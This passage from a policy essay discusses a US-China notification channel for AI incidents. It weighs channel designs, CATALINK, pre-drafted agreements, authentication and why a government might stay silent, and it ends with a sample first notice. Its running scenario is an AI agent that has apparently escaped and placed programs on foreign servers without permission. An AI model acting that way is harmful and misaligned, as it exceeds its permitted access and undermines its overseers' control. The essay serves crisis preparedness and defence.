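| Leaders or technical staff | Only leaders can call off retaliation or promise restraint | Specialists understand the logs, and can talk before politicians have taken a position |
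| Two countries or many | Two governments can agree on rules sooner, and they host most of the leading developers | An agent can spread to any country with servers, and its victims need warning too |
| Facts only or requests for help | Officials need less permission to state facts, and the recipient has nothing to refuse | Facts alone do not switch off a server |
| Emergencies only or regular exchange | Each message gets attention, and neither side can use the channel to gather intelligence | Staff get practice, and an unusual silence stands out |

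Before the September agreement, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US research organisation, provisionally recommended a voluntary channel between the two countries for factual, technical information. Regular non-emergency exchanges would keep it working. It would cover shared risks such as malfunctions, loss of control and misuse by criminals or terrorists. The two countries would use other channels for attacks that one blames on the other and for arguments about AI policy.

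Civilian agencies would run both ends of the channel, because governments tend to cut military contacts first. On the American side, Karson and Koh suggest the State Department, which already runs the US risk reduction centre, with technical support from CAISI, the part of NIST that tests advanced models. China's foreign ministry could work with the internet regulator, or the regulator could take the lead so that messages reach specialists directly. The two sides would share a standard notification form. To warrant a notification, an incident would have to endanger life or property and need an urgent large-scale response, which excludes slow problems such as a model that gradually gets worse.

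That definition may be too strict. Three compromised servers might not need a large-scale response yet, but they could within hours, and a warning is more useful if it comes before then. The threshold for sending a notice should be lower than the threshold for declaring an international emergency.

Technical staff should send the first message and have a tested way of reaching their leaders. If the intrusion has hit a power grid or a military network, a specialist's explanation may not be enough to stop a general from responding. Leaders could then use the existing hotline, and the first message would give them something concrete to discuss.

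It makes sense to start with two countries, mainly because a larger group would take years to negotiate. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, insists that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. A modest notification line avoids that dispute. But if the agent moves to Singapore, either government should be free to pass the warning on through the national cyber response teams.

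The nuclear treaties suggest a compromise on requests for help. In September 1986, governments adopted a second convention to cover assistance after an accident, so a country can give notice of an accident without asking for anything. An AI notice could include two small standard requests, to keep the logs and to check the named servers, and leave larger requests to a separate message.

The case for regular exchange is the strongest, because the risk reduction centres survived while phone lines that were used only occasionally failed. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. A weekly test and a monthly notice about something harmless to share, such as a new type of scam, would be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive,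 according to EconoTimes.

### Agreements drafted in advance

After the first notice, the two governments may need to agree on something larger, such as a joint shutdown or an exchange of investigators. Chatham House, the British think tank, recommends drafting such agreements before a crisis and leaving them dormant. Each draft would fix the scope and main obligations but include separate modules that governments could adapt to the event. They would put off the hardest questions, such as enforcement and who pays, until they decided to bring the agreement into force.

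Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. A draft was ready years before it was politically possible for governments to adopt it. That supports the general idea, but it is little evidence about a crisis measured in hours, because the amendment took years to adopt.

The nuclear accident convention is a better example. Governments adopted it five months after Chernobyl, partly because the IAEA had published guidelines in 1985 on which events to report and what to say about them. Five months would be far too slow for an incident involving an AI agent. For the first night of such an incident, the two governments need texts that officials can use without further negotiation: a notice, an acknowledgement, a correction, and perhaps a list of temporary measures that each could take on its own territory.

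### CATALINK

The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and colleagues work, has proposed a more robust line called CATALINK. It would carry short encrypted messages between the leaders of nuclear-armed states over a network with many alternative radio links, so it could keep working if the internet and telephone system failed. Each leader's office would have a simple dedicated device. The designs would be public so that every government could check them for back doors.

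China and the United States would not trust each other's terminals, and open designs solve that problem. A Norwegian encryption machine served the same purpose on the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. Several countries could also join the same network, instead of each pair building its own.

CATALINK would be most useful if an AI agent had disrupted ordinary communications and leaders feared a military attack. It is less suitable for a first report about three servers, because technicians could exchange that report over several ordinary routes. It could not have helped in 1999 or 2001, because the existing line worked but nobody answered it.

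### Why a government might stay silent

A warning can reveal the sender's capabilities and weaknesses to a rival, including which systems are in trouble, how quickly the sender noticed, and that its best people will be busy for the next few hours. The sender can limit this by describing effects and leaving out methods. The address of an affected server is useful to the recipient, but the model's name and how it escaped can wait. The recipient would probably find much of the rest in its own logs anyway.

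This reply fails when what's on the foreign server is valuable. If thieves had copied an American model's weights to a machine in Shanghai, giving Chinese officials the address might hand them the model. Karson and Koh include theft by third parties among the risks the channel should cover, but the US government would probably try almost anything else first in that case.

The recipient may also suspect a trick. A government could attack its rival and then send a warning about a runaway agent to delay the response. A warning should reassure Chinese officials less the more easily an attacker could have sent the same one. Suppose they at first think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They guess that a government with a real accident would send a warning 80% of the time, and that an attacker would send a false one 40% of the time. The warning should then raise their estimate of the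 chance of an accident from 50% to only 67%.

A message can be more convincing if it also lists every server and account the agent is known to have used. Suppose 60% of honest governments would send such a list, but only 5% of attackers would, because it would spoil their attack. The chance of an accident then rises to 92%. These figures are invented, but they show why assurances matter less than details that the recipient can check and that would hurt an attacker to reveal. Whatever the message contains, the recipient should keep defending its systems.

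Lawyers and diplomats will worry that a warning amounts to an admission of responsibility. After the Hainan collision in 2001, China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days while the two governments negotiated a letter. The letter used "very sorry" twice without quite apologising, and China presented it as an apology. Governments will not have time to negotiate such wording during an emergency, so the agreement should state in advance that a notice does not accept responsibility or give up any claim. The standard form should also have no field for naming who is responsible.

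Finally, the message may go unanswered. A written notice works better than a telephone call in this case because it arrives even if nobody has permission to talk. The receiving system can acknowledge it automatically, and a technician can start checking servers while the leadership decides on a reply. The sender should still plan to send the same text through the embassy and the national cyber response team if there is no answer after, say, 15 minutes.

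### What authentication can settle between rivals

Codes and signatures would stop a third country, a criminal or the agent itself from forging a confession or a threat. The governments don't need to trust a shared issuing authority, because their diplomats can exchange keys and code sheets by hand.

Authentication can't show that a message is true. In December 1979, President Carter used the hotline to Moscow to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops. Carter publicly called this false, although he had no reason to doubt that the reply came from Brezhnev.

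Authentication also can't show that the desk knows what the rest of its government is doing. An honest official at the State Department might report an accident without knowing that an intelligence agency was behind it, so the standard notice should not include a sentence such as "our government did not order this". The desk often couldn't verify that claim in the first hour, and if the sentence became customary, omitting it would look like a confession.

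Rival governments may also prefer a weaker kind of proof than companies do. A signed notice lets the recipient prove to others exactly what the sender wrote. With a shared-key code, the recipient could still leak the text but couldn't prove that it was genuine. A government that fears its warning will be quoted at a press conference may therefore write more candidly with a shared-key code.

### A first message

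By 03:00, one cloud provider has found the connections to China in its records and told CISA, which passes them to the desk that runs the American end of the channel. The desk sends this:

> This is notice 1, sent at 03:05 US Pacific time (19:05 in Beijing). Between 01:50 and 02:30, two cloud accounts in the United States connected to three servers in China. We attach the addresses and times. The cloud provider's records confirm the connections. The accounts have been frozen since 02:30. Programs, possibly including an AI agent, may still be running on the three servers. We do not know who or what controlled the accounts, what the purpose was, or whether the activity has spread. Please confirm receipt and name a technical contact. We ask you to keep the servers' records and check what is running on them. We will write again by 03:35, even if we have nothing new.

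The notice avoids the words "attack" and "sorry", and it doesn't name the developer, whose role is still uncertain. Chinese engineers can compare the addresses and times with their own records within minutes, without having to accept any American explanation. The promise of another message at 03:35 matters because Beijing might otherwise read half an hour of silence as a bad sign.

If the developer discovers at 04:00 that the agent was running an approved test, the desk has to report that too. If the test put programs on three Chinese servers without their owners' permission, Beijing will still consider it a real intrusion, so the desk should specify in its correction which parts of the first notice still stand rather than call the whole incident a false alarm.
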